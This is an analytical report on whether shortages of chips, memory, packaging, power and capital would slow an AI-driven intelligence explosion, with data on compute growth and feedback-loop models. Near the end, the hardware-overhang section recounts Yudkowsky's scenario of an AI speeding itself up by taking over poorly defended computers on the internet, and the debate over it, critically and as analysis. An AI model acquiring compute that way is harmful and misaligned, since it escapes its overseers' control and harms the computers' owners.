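Reinforcement learning starts from an existing model, so a laboratory can produce a better one without repeating the pretraining. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gave about the same gain as using ten times the pretraining compute. But reasoning models use more inference compute, so a laboratory with fixed chips could run fewer of them as researchers. A small step, such as the one-point difference on the ECI between Claude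 Opus 4.7 and 4.8, could also have come from further training of the same base model, though this can't be determined from the score alone.

It is much less clear whether gains from reinforcement learning depend on scale as strongly as those from pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their experiments. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found that its scaling laws were still largely unpublished and that data on training compute since 2024 were scarce. The three-month figure from 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to how long a laboratory now needs for a new generation.

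Reinforcement learning could make that time harder to shorten. The model attempts a task, receives a reward and has its parameters updated before trying again. In a hypothetical run with 300 sequential rounds of eight-hour attempts, training would take 100 days. Extra chips would not help much, because they allow more attempts at once without making each attempt shorter. Laboratories can start new attempts before the old ones finish, but the model then learns from attempts made by a slightly outdated version of itself. Faster inference would also shorten the attempts, except for the time an agent spends waiting for its programs and experiments to finish.

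## How fast can the supply of chips and power grow?

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (probably between 2.7 and 4.1), doubling every seven months. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running, because data centres need time to install new chips.

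Chip companies seldom say how many accelerators they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number mainly from their revenue and estimated chip prices. It estimates that Nvidia sold about 790,000 H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024, worth about $20 billion at $25,000 each. It then converts every chip to H100 equivalents based on peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A Google TPU v7 counts as 2.3 H100s, and an H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, counts as 0.15.

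Most of these estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. They are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon. The total leaves out smaller manufacturers and does not subtract chips that have gone out of service. The records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other companies. Unless Epoch AI corrected for the missing early chips, the growth rate since 2022 is somewhat too high.

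### Growth in 2026

Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Sales show signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says these are not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not yet contributed to the company's reported sales as of July 2026. The total stock of AI compute grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, a doubling time of a little under nine months.

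If sales grow 2.5-fold every year, the stock eventually grows about 2.5-fold a year too. The table shows this in millions of H100 equivalents, starting from a stock of 20 million that tripled in 2025. The last two columns show what happens if sales stop growing after 2026.

| Year | Sold, if sales keep growing | Stock at year-end | Growth of stock | Stock with flat sales after 2026 | Growth of stock |
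|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0× | 20 | 3.0× |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7× | 53 | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6× | 87 | 1.6× |
| 2028 | 208 | 345 | 2.5× | 120 | 1.4× |

Even if chip factories never expanded again, the world would have more than twice as much compute at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2026. But growth at these rates would not help much in an intelligence explosion that lasted only months. At 2.6-fold a year, the stock of compute grows by about 60 per cent in six months, whereas algorithmic efficiency would improve 64-fold if it doubled every month. Over five years, though, the same growth rate would multiply the stock of compute by almost 120.

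### More room for agents than for experiments

Peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many AI agents a chip can run, because the size and speed of its memory also matter a great deal. When an agent works on a long task, the chip has to read a large amount of stored context for each new token. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li uses Epoch AI's index for this kind of work to compare the stock of chips in 2025 and 2026, and finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

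According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, the index assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. Under these conditions, one Nvidia GB300 chip can do the work of eight H200s. In mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, made up half of the world's 8-bit compute but 73 per cent of its capacity for agents.

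These figures are calculated from chip specifications. When Epoch AI checked them against the model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half its calculated speed. If older chips come closer to their calculated speeds, capacity for agents grew less than 4.6-fold. Growth will probably also slow, because the next chip, the Rubin VR200, offers only about a 2.2-fold gain per chip over the GB300.

A laboratory whose hardware changed in line with the world's could run 4.6 times as many agents as a year earlier, but had only 2.6 times as much compute for experiments. New hardware may therefore make experimental compute scarcer relative to AI labour, even before models become more efficient. Compute for running agents may still be scarce, since *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of inference.

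### Wafers

An accelerator needs three scarce inputs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processor on a silicon wafer, using extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply the processor with data. TSMC then joins the processor and the memory on a thin, densely wired layer of silicon, a form of packaging called CoWoS.

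The next table combines figures from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip component data with its estimate of how much of each component went to the four largest American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD).

| Component | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Share used by the four designers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers (3 and 5 nm) | 2.5 million | 3.8 million | 1.5× | about 12% |
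| High-bandwidth memory, by value | $18 billion | $35 billion | 1.9× | over 90% |
| CoWoS wafers per month, at year-end | 35,000–40,000 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× | over 90% |

The supply of every component grew more slowly than the amount of compute sold. AI chip designers made up the difference by getting more operations out of each wafer and by taking a larger share of the memory. They can no longer increase their share of memory or packaging by much, but they could take a much larger share of wafers, most of which still go into phones, PCs and other products. If accelerators needed twice as many advanced wafers every year and total production kept growing by half, their share would rise from 12 to 50 per cent in about five years. AI companies could get these wafers by outbidding other customers, without waiting for a new factory.

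That calculation probably overstates how much room there is. AI data centres also need ordinary processors and networking chips, which compete for the same wafers. High-performance computing, which includes these chips as well as accelerators, brought in 68 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ*. Demand is also moving to the newest production lines. Nvidia's Rubin chips need the 3-nanometre process, which accounted for little more than a third of the wafers in the table in 2025.

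SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that TSMC has about 20 plants under way at once, up from four or five in the past. On 15 October 2026, chairman C. C. Wei announced a timetable for new plants making 3-nanometre wafers, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*. One in Tainan should start production in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027 and one in Japan in 2028. TSMC added another Tainan plant, due in the first half of 2028, because demand exceeded its expectations.

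Even TSMC, which builds quickly, needs about a year and a half from announcing an extra plant to producing its first wafers. In Arizona the building is finished, but installing the machines and starting production will take until the third quarter of 2027. TSMC can get some 3-nanometre wafers sooner by converting 5-nanometre lines. It also expects to more than double its capacity for the newer 2-nanometre process in 2027, but DonanımHaber's *TSMC, 2 nm'de gaza basıyor* reports that Apple has taken more than half of the initial output.

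TSMC could probably afford to expand faster. Its capital spending in 2026, at most $64 billion, is about a sixteenth of what the world is spending on AI infrastructure. Analysts forecast that it will spend $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027, an increase of 17 to 41 per cent, while the big cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70 per cent a year. TSMC has good reason to expand more slowly than its customers want, because its factories take many years to pay for themselves and demand for AI could fall before they do.

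TSMC's caution also means that a shortage elsewhere can reduce the supply of wafers years later. The company has sent staff to the United States to check how far its customers' customers have got in building their data centres and whether they have electricity. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* reports that TSMC considers possible power shortages, construction delays and a lack of memory when planning new capacity. Wei called the findings positive.

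### Memory and packaging

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC eased it by nearly doubling its packaging capacity within a year, and memory then became the bottleneck. Newer chips need much more memory, with Nvidia's B300 carrying 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. The four chip designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

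All three memory makers have sold nearly everything they can produce. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the lithography machines to equip them. Epoch AI expects the shortage to continue through 2027, and SK Hynix expects one through 2030. If customers willing to pay for production lines still have to wait this long, more money can do little to speed up supply in the short run.

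Export controls changed who gets the memory. In December 2024 alone, just before new American restrictions took full effect, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers. The restrictions then closed most of that market, and the four American designers took nearly the entire supply in the second half of 2025. This shifted memory from Chinese laboratories to American ones without adding to the world's total. American laboratories could gain that share only once, so further growth in their supply has to come from new factories.

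Packaging is also still in short supply. Industry estimates put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, about 43 per cent more than a year earlier. In October Wei said demand still exceeded supply despite large increases every year. DonanımHaber reports a forecast of 80 per cent growth in advanced packaging for 2027, but the figure is second-hand, and growth that fast would reverse the slowdown of 2026.

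Making a chip takes months, even after the factories are built. TSMC finishes the processor about ten weeks before the accelerator is sold, and packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale. A laboratory that suddenly wanted more chips would therefore have to take them from another customer or wait for new factories.

### Data centres and electricity

Finished chips need a building with power and cooling. Developers have taken the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the building is ready, installation is quick. In early 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to go from receiving chips to serving paying customers. By the end of the year, it took weeks.

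Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (3.3-fold a year), while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3-fold a year). Better chips therefore deliver about 1.4 times as much compute per watt each year. Power can grow more slowly than compute as a result, but it must still more than double each year to keep up this pace.

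Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, $1 trillion a year pays for about 20 gigawatts. If spending grew 70 per cent a year and the cost per gigawatt stayed the same, the world would need 34 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027 and 58 in 2028.

Some analysts think electricity will keep up. The chip analyst Dylan Patel thinks the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year with gas plants, reopened nuclear reactors and grid improvements (*3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of his talk). On the estimate above, that would cover the whole world's needs in 2026 but only about a third in 2028, when other countries would have to supply the rest. Patel also says part of the companies' 2025 spending is for turbines and power contracts for 2027 to 2029, so they have started to prepare.

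Construction in the United States has been slower than planned. ServerNews cites a report from June that developers had begun work on only half of the data centres due to open in 2026. A large site takes well over a year to build, so most of the others will open late or not at all. Some projects also have trouble connecting to the grid. Texas has paused grid approvals, and a large Oracle data centre in Wisconsin met resistance to its connection in October. American developers depend on electrical equipment from China, which tariffs and sanctions make harder to get.

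Chinese laboratories face a different limit. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own Ascend chips, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

### Which shortage matters most?

Epoch AI considers memory the tightest constraint and expects wafers to become a more serious problem over the next few years. Patel agrees about both but dismisses power as a major constraint. Wei's company still has too little packaging capacity. The Information considers capital the main bottleneck and presented that view to a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These cloud companies must raise money to buy chips before they can rent them out, so capital may well be the tightest limit for them even if it isn't for Anthropic or Google.

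Companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. Customers who offer to pay for a memory supplier's factory have money but can't get enough memory. Rental prices for accelerators rose about 30 per cent in 2026, which confirms that running chips are scarce, but a shortage of either memory or electricity would have that effect. If power were the tightest constraint everywhere, unused chips should be piling up in warehouses, but the one large stockpile that Epoch AI mentions, about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, was probably waiting for permission to export to China.

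Memory therefore looks like the main limit on the number of chips in 2026, while power limits where and when companies can use them. A delay at one site has little effect on the total number of chips in use if its chips can go to another site, but moving them becomes harder as spare sites run out. Expanding capacity at one step of production also soon creates a shortage at another. When packaging capacity doubled, chip designers bought all the remaining memory.

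### Who pays for the chips?

Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. In the United States, investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4 per cent of GDP in the first quarter, twice its earlier level. Epoch AI projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they can increase spending only by borrowing, selling shares or drawing on savings.

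So far, lenders have been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. They lent another $15.2 billion to build five data centres with a total capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. Together, the two deals come to roughly $45 billion per gigawatt, close to Huang's estimate.

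Companies that profit from selling the hardware guarantee much of this debt, though they did not lend the money. If Anthropic stops paying for the TPUs, Broadcom, which helps make them, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors accepted 5.75 per cent interest on the largest part of this protected debt, but wanted 8.5 per cent on the unprotected $4.5 billion, which would also be repaid last. Google gives similar support to the data centres.

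Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. The case is good evidence that a fast-growing laboratory can raise tens of billions of dollars before it has the revenue to match, but weaker evidence about the next stage, in which Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts in the same way by 2028. At the price of the first deal, the computing systems alone would cost about $700 billion. The guarantors' business also depends on AI, so if demand collapsed, lenders would need the guarantees when the guarantors were least able to honor them.

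### How long could 3.3-fold growth continue?

For the stock of compute to keep growing 3.3-fold a year, annual sales of compute must also grow 3.3-fold. Spending can grow more slowly because compute is getting cheaper. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49 per cent a year since 2023. At that rate, spending would have to grow 2.2-fold a year (3.3/1.49).

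Suppose spending starts at 1 per cent of world output in 2026, output grows 5 per cent a year in money terms, and the price of compute determines the cost of the whole data centre. Spending as a share of output then grows about 2.1-fold a year (2.2/1.05). It reaches 5 per cent after 2.2 years and 10 per cent after 3.1 years, in late 2029. Total world investment, including housing and roads, is roughly a quarter of output, so AI would by then take a large part of it.

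The table repeats the calculation for the slower recent growth in sales, and for performance per dollar growing by only 30 per cent a year, the long-run average that Epoch AI uses elsewhere.

| Growth in compute sold per year | Gain in performance per dollar | Growth in spending per year | Years to 5% of world output | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | 49% | 2.2× | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 3.3× | 30% | 2.5× | 1.8 | 2.6 |
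| 2.5× | 49% | 1.7× | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 2.5× | 30% | 1.9× | 2.7 | 3.8 |

The third row is close to what has happened recently. Cloud companies' spending has grown 1.7-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.49 gives about 2.5, which matches the growth Josh You found in the compute sold.

A large part of the price of chips is profit, so competition could make them cheaper and extend these periods. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales reports that Nvidia's revenue from computing products was $111 billion in the first three quarters of its 2026 fiscal year, which ended in October 2025. That is more than twice what all four American designers spent on chip components in all of 2025. But halving the price of compute would add only about 11 months to the period in the first row. Memory shortages have the opposite effect, because they make every accelerator more expensive.

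A single laboratory's compute can grow faster than the world's total for a while if the laboratory takes a larger share. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled each year. If the two largest independent laboratories started with a fifth of the world's compute and kept outgrowing the total at that rate, they would have about four-fifths within five years, and their compute could then grow no faster than the world's supply.

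Growth in compute would slow but not stop when spending reached its limit. If spending then stayed at a constant share of world output and performance per dollar rose 49 per cent a year, sales of compute would still grow 1.56-fold a year. A stock of compute that had been growing 3.3-fold a year would grow 2.1-fold in the first year after the limit, 1.8-fold in the second and 1.7-fold in the third. Epoch AI also sees no reason to expect a "wall", but thinks fourfold annual growth could last only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

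## Could AI progress lead to more hardware?

AI could increase the supply of compute by designing better chips, running automated factories that make more chips, and earning the money to pay for them. All three take longer than improving software, because a factory still has to make the chips.

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops and estimate how much each could multiply effective compute before it reached a physical limit.

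| Feedback loop | What AI does | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Software | improves algorithms, data and tools | about 10^13-fold |
| Chip technology | does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | about 200-fold with current technology, about 10^6-fold in all |
| Chip production | builds more chips, using robots | about 10^5-fold on Earth |

The larger figure for chip technology comes from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing needs to erase one bit of information. If each operation erases about ten bits, chips could perform at most 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 today. The figure for production assumes that AI chips could use 100 times their current share of the world's electricity, and that solar panels on Earth could raise total energy capture 3,000-fold.

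We can't infer much about the next few years from these limits, because they are so distant. Compute per watt has been growing about 1.4-fold a year, and at that rate a 200-fold gain would take nearly 16 years. If research went ten times as fast, the same gain would take about a year and a half, plus the time to manufacture each new generation.

### Chips designed by AI

Between 1971 and 2014, chip capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort grew eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of capacity. *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* explains how such gains could become a feedback loop. If an AI can do a human designer's job, doubling the number of computers lets it work on two design problems at once, and developers can use some of the extra compute to train a more capable AI.

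The figure of five is probably too high, because the same simple method overstated the returns for the Stockfish chess engine almost threefold. Chip makers also needed ever more expensive factories to get those gains.

Design software has used machine learning since the early 2020s to arrange a chip's parts and wiring. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, newer agents can run several design tools in turn, read the results, change the design and try again. Engineers still choose the architecture and make the fundamental decisions.

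Google has used AI to design chips for longer than most companies. Its AlphaChip system decides where to place the blocks of a chip, and Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that AlphaChip's layouts for the Trillium TPU needed 6.2 per cent less wiring than those of human experts. Shorter wires save power and time, but 6 per cent less wiring does not make a chip 6 per cent faster. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, could not reproduce AlphaChip's advantage over other methods. Google replied that they had skipped the step in which the system learns from earlier chips.

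AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that writes and tests variations of programs, simplified a circuit for a later TPU. Its larger reported gains were in software. By 2025 it had freed 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity through better scheduling and shortened the training of Gemini, Google's main AI model, by 1 per cent. When compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a 0.7 per cent gain equals about two days of growth. However, such gains work on chips that Google already owns.

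In 2026 several companies claimed that AI had designed whole chips. In *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*, Kundu describes an agent from the startup Verkor that turned a 219-word specification into the layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. In simulation, the processor was about as fast as a cheap Intel chip from 2011.

Architect Labs announced a more relevant case in August. Two human architects wrote a specification, and the company's AI designed and tested an accelerator called Redwood in under two weeks. The company claims that Redwood outperforms Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for robots and other devices. So far Redwood exists only on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that engineers use for prototypes. The Russian site iXBT reports that the prototype produced 12.1 tokens a second with a very small language model, while the Jetson produced 28. Architect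 Labs projects 49 for a manufactured version. The prototype would reach that figure if its speed rose in proportion to its clock rate, from 250 to 1,020 megahertz, and nothing else, such as memory, limited it.

OpenAI's Jalapeño, an inference chip developed with Broadcom, is closer to the hardware that laboratories use. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), which reproduces an investment newsletter, reports that the chip took about nine months to reach tape-out, when designers send the finished design to the factory, compared with the usual 18 to 24. The newsletter credits AI with shortening design cycles in general, but Broadcom's years of experience with custom accelerators probably explain part of Jalapeño's short schedule.

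More companies may soon have such tools. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Synopsys, a leading maker of design software, plans to make a platform with seven specialised agents generally available by the end of the year. But better agents could be difficult to train because, as Huxiu points out, most real designs remain inside chip companies.

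Faster design shortens only part of the wait for a new chip. After tape-out, the factory must still make samples, engineers test them, and production ramp up. Suppose these steps take 12 months and design takes 21. If AI cuts design to one month, the total falls from 33 months to 13, and even faster design can save at most one more month.

AI may also help less with manufacturing research than with circuit design. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will speed up research less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments than in fields that can rely on reasoning and simulation. Circuit designers can simulate much of their work, but researchers developing a new manufacturing process must make and measure wafers.

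Once a better chip is in production, it can raise total compute quickly. The world's stock of compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If every chip sold in such a year did twice as much work for the same wafers, memory and power, total compute at the end of the year would be about 60 per cent higher than without the improvement.

### Automated chip factories

A better design still needs factory capacity. If AI and robots could build factories, including factories for more robots, growth in physical production could drive further growth, as progress in software research might. *The industrial explosion* describes how this could happen in three stages.

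In the first stage, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. This estimate assumes that workers become about twice as productive, that better-run organisations triple output, and that twice as many people do manual work. In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers. With current physical technology and full automation of cognitive labour, the robots and their factories could double in number about once a year. The final stage, nanotechnology, is much more speculative.

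Doubling every year is slower than the recent 2.6-fold growth in AI compute. But AI compute has grown so fast partly by taking a larger share of the world's chip components and investment. Once it can no longer increase that share, its growth will depend on the growth of industry as a whole, and doubling every year would be far faster than industry grows today.

Economic theory supports the basic argument. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of full automation and finds that growth would rise dramatically if machines could produce more machines without human labour. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* adds that AI labour is already far cheaper than human labour for tasks such as transcription and routine translation, and that its cost is falling quickly.

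AI Frontiers analyses the speed of such growth with input–output tables, which record how much each industry needs from the others. The tables treat industries separately, which matters for chips because one slow supplier can hold back the rest. If robots and buildings doubled every year but the supply of lithography machines doubled only every three years, chip factories could eventually grow by only about 26 per cent a year, unless they found a way to use fewer of these machines.

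Chip production may be one of the harder industries to speed up, because it depends on ASML and even TSMC needs a year and a half to add a plant. Chip factories already employ few manual workers relative to their cost, so cheap robots would help more with building a factory than with running it.

The loop would also start from a small base. If robot-built factories began with 1 per cent of the world's chip-making capacity and doubled every year, they would take almost seven years to match the world's original capacity. AI-directed human workers could expand production sooner, but they would need the same suppliers and permits.

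*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines nine arguments against expecting very fast growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. It considers most of them unlikely to be decisive, but leaves open whether physical bottlenecks would be, and concludes that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted. That caution seems right for chips in particular, since no one has yet shown that robots can build and equip an advanced chip factory.

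### Revenue as a feedback loop

A developer with a better model can buy more chips without designing or making any. The model earns more revenue or attracts more investment, the money pays for chips, and the chips help to produce a still better model. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, so hardware is no longer an outside input:

*pc/(1 − d) + yt + cye/(1 − d) > 1*

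Each letter is an elasticity, and the first three come from the original condition:

- *d* is the direct effect of better algorithms on the pace of discovery.
- *p* is the effect of AI capability on the pace of discovery.
- *c* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability.
- *y* is the effect of AI capability on the money available for investment.
- *t* is the effect of training compute and data on AI capability.
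- *e* is the effect of compute for experiments and AI researchers on the pace of discovery.

Dividing by 1 − *d* accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If *d* is 0.4, the feedback through AI has to contribute at least 0.6, and dividing by 0.6 makes the threshold 1. The condition applies when neither the direct effect nor the loop through training can sustain an acceleration alone.

Rough figures show how three loops that are each too weak could be strong enough together.

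| Loop | Term | What happens | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | *pc/(1 − d)* | Better algorithms make AI more capable, and AI finds better algorithms | 0.60 |
| Training | *yt* | More capable AI brings in money for training compute, which makes AI more capable | 0.42 |
| Research compute | *cye/(1 − d)* | Better algorithms make AI more capable, and the extra money pays for experiments and AI researchers | 0.28 |
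| Sum | | | 1.30 |

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each ECI point raises research productivity by 9 per cent. Acceleration would require 15 per cent. The strength of the core loop is the first figure divided by the second.

For the training loop, Cunningham and colleagues cite AI companies' revenue growing about threefold a year. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grew 13.5-fold. One per cent more effective compute then came with 0.42 per cent more revenue (ln 3/ln 13.5). The example assumes that the extra revenue buys 0.42 per cent more training compute, and it leaves out data.

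The same money also buys 0.42 per cent more research compute. If compute makes up two-thirds of research spending and the return to research, *r*, is 1, the third loop has a strength of 0.28.

The sum is not good evidence that self-sustaining acceleration has begun. The example assumes better models caused all the growth in revenue, though some of it came from new customers for things AI could already do. If better models explain only half of that growth, the sum is 0.95. The loops also work at different speeds. A laboratory can use a better algorithm within weeks, but its revenue doesn't help until the laboratory has bought chips and got them running.

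Investors can shorten part of this delay. Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories' budgets depend largely on what investors expect, so funding may arrive before the revenue does. The feedback loop through the whole economy is weaker for now. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

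*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models many fields of research that help one another. For example, suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up discovery by 0.7 per cent in software and 0.4 per cent in chip technology, and that a 1 per cent improvement in chip technology speeds up discovery by 0.7 per cent in chip technology and 0.4 per cent in software. Neither field can sustain an acceleration alone, but the two can sustain one together, because when both improve by 1 per cent, discovery in each speeds up by 1.1 per cent.

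In a simple simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning infinite growth in the model, within six years. That is long enough to build several rounds of chip factories, so construction delays alone do not refute the result. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent a singularity if tasks are automated fast enough. Automation at that speed is much less certain in factories and on building sites than in software.

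### What extra money buys when factories are full

Cunningham and colleagues' condition assumes that 1 per cent more money buys 1 per cent more new chips. They defend this for a single company, which can grow without much effect on prices. The assumption is poor for the whole industry when factories are full, because extra spending then raises the price of the same chips.

The result depends on how much more manufacturers supply when prices rise. The table shows what happens if total spending on chips doubles, and how each case affects the sum of the three loops in the example.

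| Extra chips for a 1% higher price | Change in price | Change in number of chips | Sum of the loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.00× | 1.00× | 0.60 |
| 0.25% | 1.74× | 1.15× | 0.74 |
| 1% | 1.41× | 1.41× | 0.95 |
| 4% | 1.15× | 1.74× | 1.16 |
| no limit | 1.00× | 2.00× | 1.30 |

In this example, the sum exceeds 1 only if a 1 per cent higher price brings more than about 1.3 per cent more chips.

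The amount of compute sold up to 2026 has grown faster than cloud companies' spending, which does not support the strongest version of the objection. But much of that growth came from better chips, so factories expanded by less than the growth in compute.

TSMC's packaging capacity measures that expansion more directly. Its growth of about 43 per cent in 2026, compared with about 70 per cent for cloud companies' spending, implies about 0.67 per cent more capacity for every 1 per cent more spending. At that ratio, the sum in the example would be 1.07, barely above the threshold. But TSMC had to plan this capacity in advance, so the ratio describes how supply responds over a year or more.

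Over a few months, the supply of hardware hardly responds to demand. Rental prices for accelerators rose about 30 per cent in 2026, although existing chips normally become cheaper as better ones arrive. Even customers who offer to pay for a memory maker's new production lines have to wait.

High demand eventually brings more chips, but the extra plant that TSMC added in Tainan in response will not start production until 2028. A developer that earns more from a better model in late 2026 may therefore have to wait more than a year for new factories to produce more chips, unless it can outbid another buyer for existing ones.

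## Could an AI or its developer redirect or acquire existing compute?

A developer that has to wait more than a year for new factories could still get more research compute from existing chips. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents that were probably running worldwide. About half of its share went to R&D. If OpenAI had put the other half into research and taken over everyone else's chips too, it would have had 14 to 18 times as much research compute without any new chips. No company could do all of this in practice, but some smaller steps are realistic.

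### Hardware overhang

In *Hard takeoff* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described how an AI could suddenly speed up by acquiring existing hardware. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that improved itself so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years, until it gained vastly more computing power by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet. In a lawful version, the AI finds a service with almost unlimited demand, rents a huge number of computers and needs only half of them to pay the bills.

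Yudkowsky allowed that 10,000 times the computing power might make the AI improve itself only ten times as fast. But he argued that every later improvement would also run on 10,000 times the hardware, so it would do more to produce the next one. He compared this to a pile of uranium, which sustains a chain reaction only if it is large enough.

The post was part of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later published as a book. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of a scenario Hanson doubts, in which a small team with resources "tiny on a global scale" makes a big innovation in AI software. That team would be competing with the rest of the world, which has nearly all the hardware and keeps improving its own software. Hanson finds it implausible that one project could quickly match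 it.

In his 2008 post, Yudkowsky also used "hardware overhang" to mean computers that were already very fast but that nobody yet knew how to use for thinking. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which large quantities of hardware can be diverted to running powerful AI as soon as someone develops the software. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) argues that if computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find, a lot of cheap hardware will be available when someone finds them. Developers could then copy the AI across that hardware, and AIs would soon outnumber people. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had made the same argument in a 2012 essay, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used it as one reason to expect a fast transition from human-level AI to something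 far more capable.

In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, several readers found this unconvincing. They argued that if hardware is cheap and useful, a developer will already be using a lot of it before its AI reaches human level. A slightly less capable AI could also have run on the same hardware a little earlier, so progress should come in smaller steps. One reader replied that the AI might not work at all until a final insight made it work. The same reader conceded that the sudden jump would then come from the insight, which would itself need explaining.

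Events since then have mostly supported the objection. Developers found methods that benefit from almost any amount of compute, and were rapidly enlarging their training runs long before AI systems could do much research. Rising rental prices in 2026 also suggest that few accelerators are idle. Owners can still divert existing chips to AI research, but most of those chips are now in use, so diverting them would displace other work.

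### Taking chips from customers

The quickest way for a laboratory to get more research compute is to stop serving some of its customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. At that split, moving every chip to research would double its research compute, equivalent to seven months of ordinary growth in the world's stock of AI compute. Moving half of the chips that serve customers would raise research compute by half, equivalent to four months of growth.

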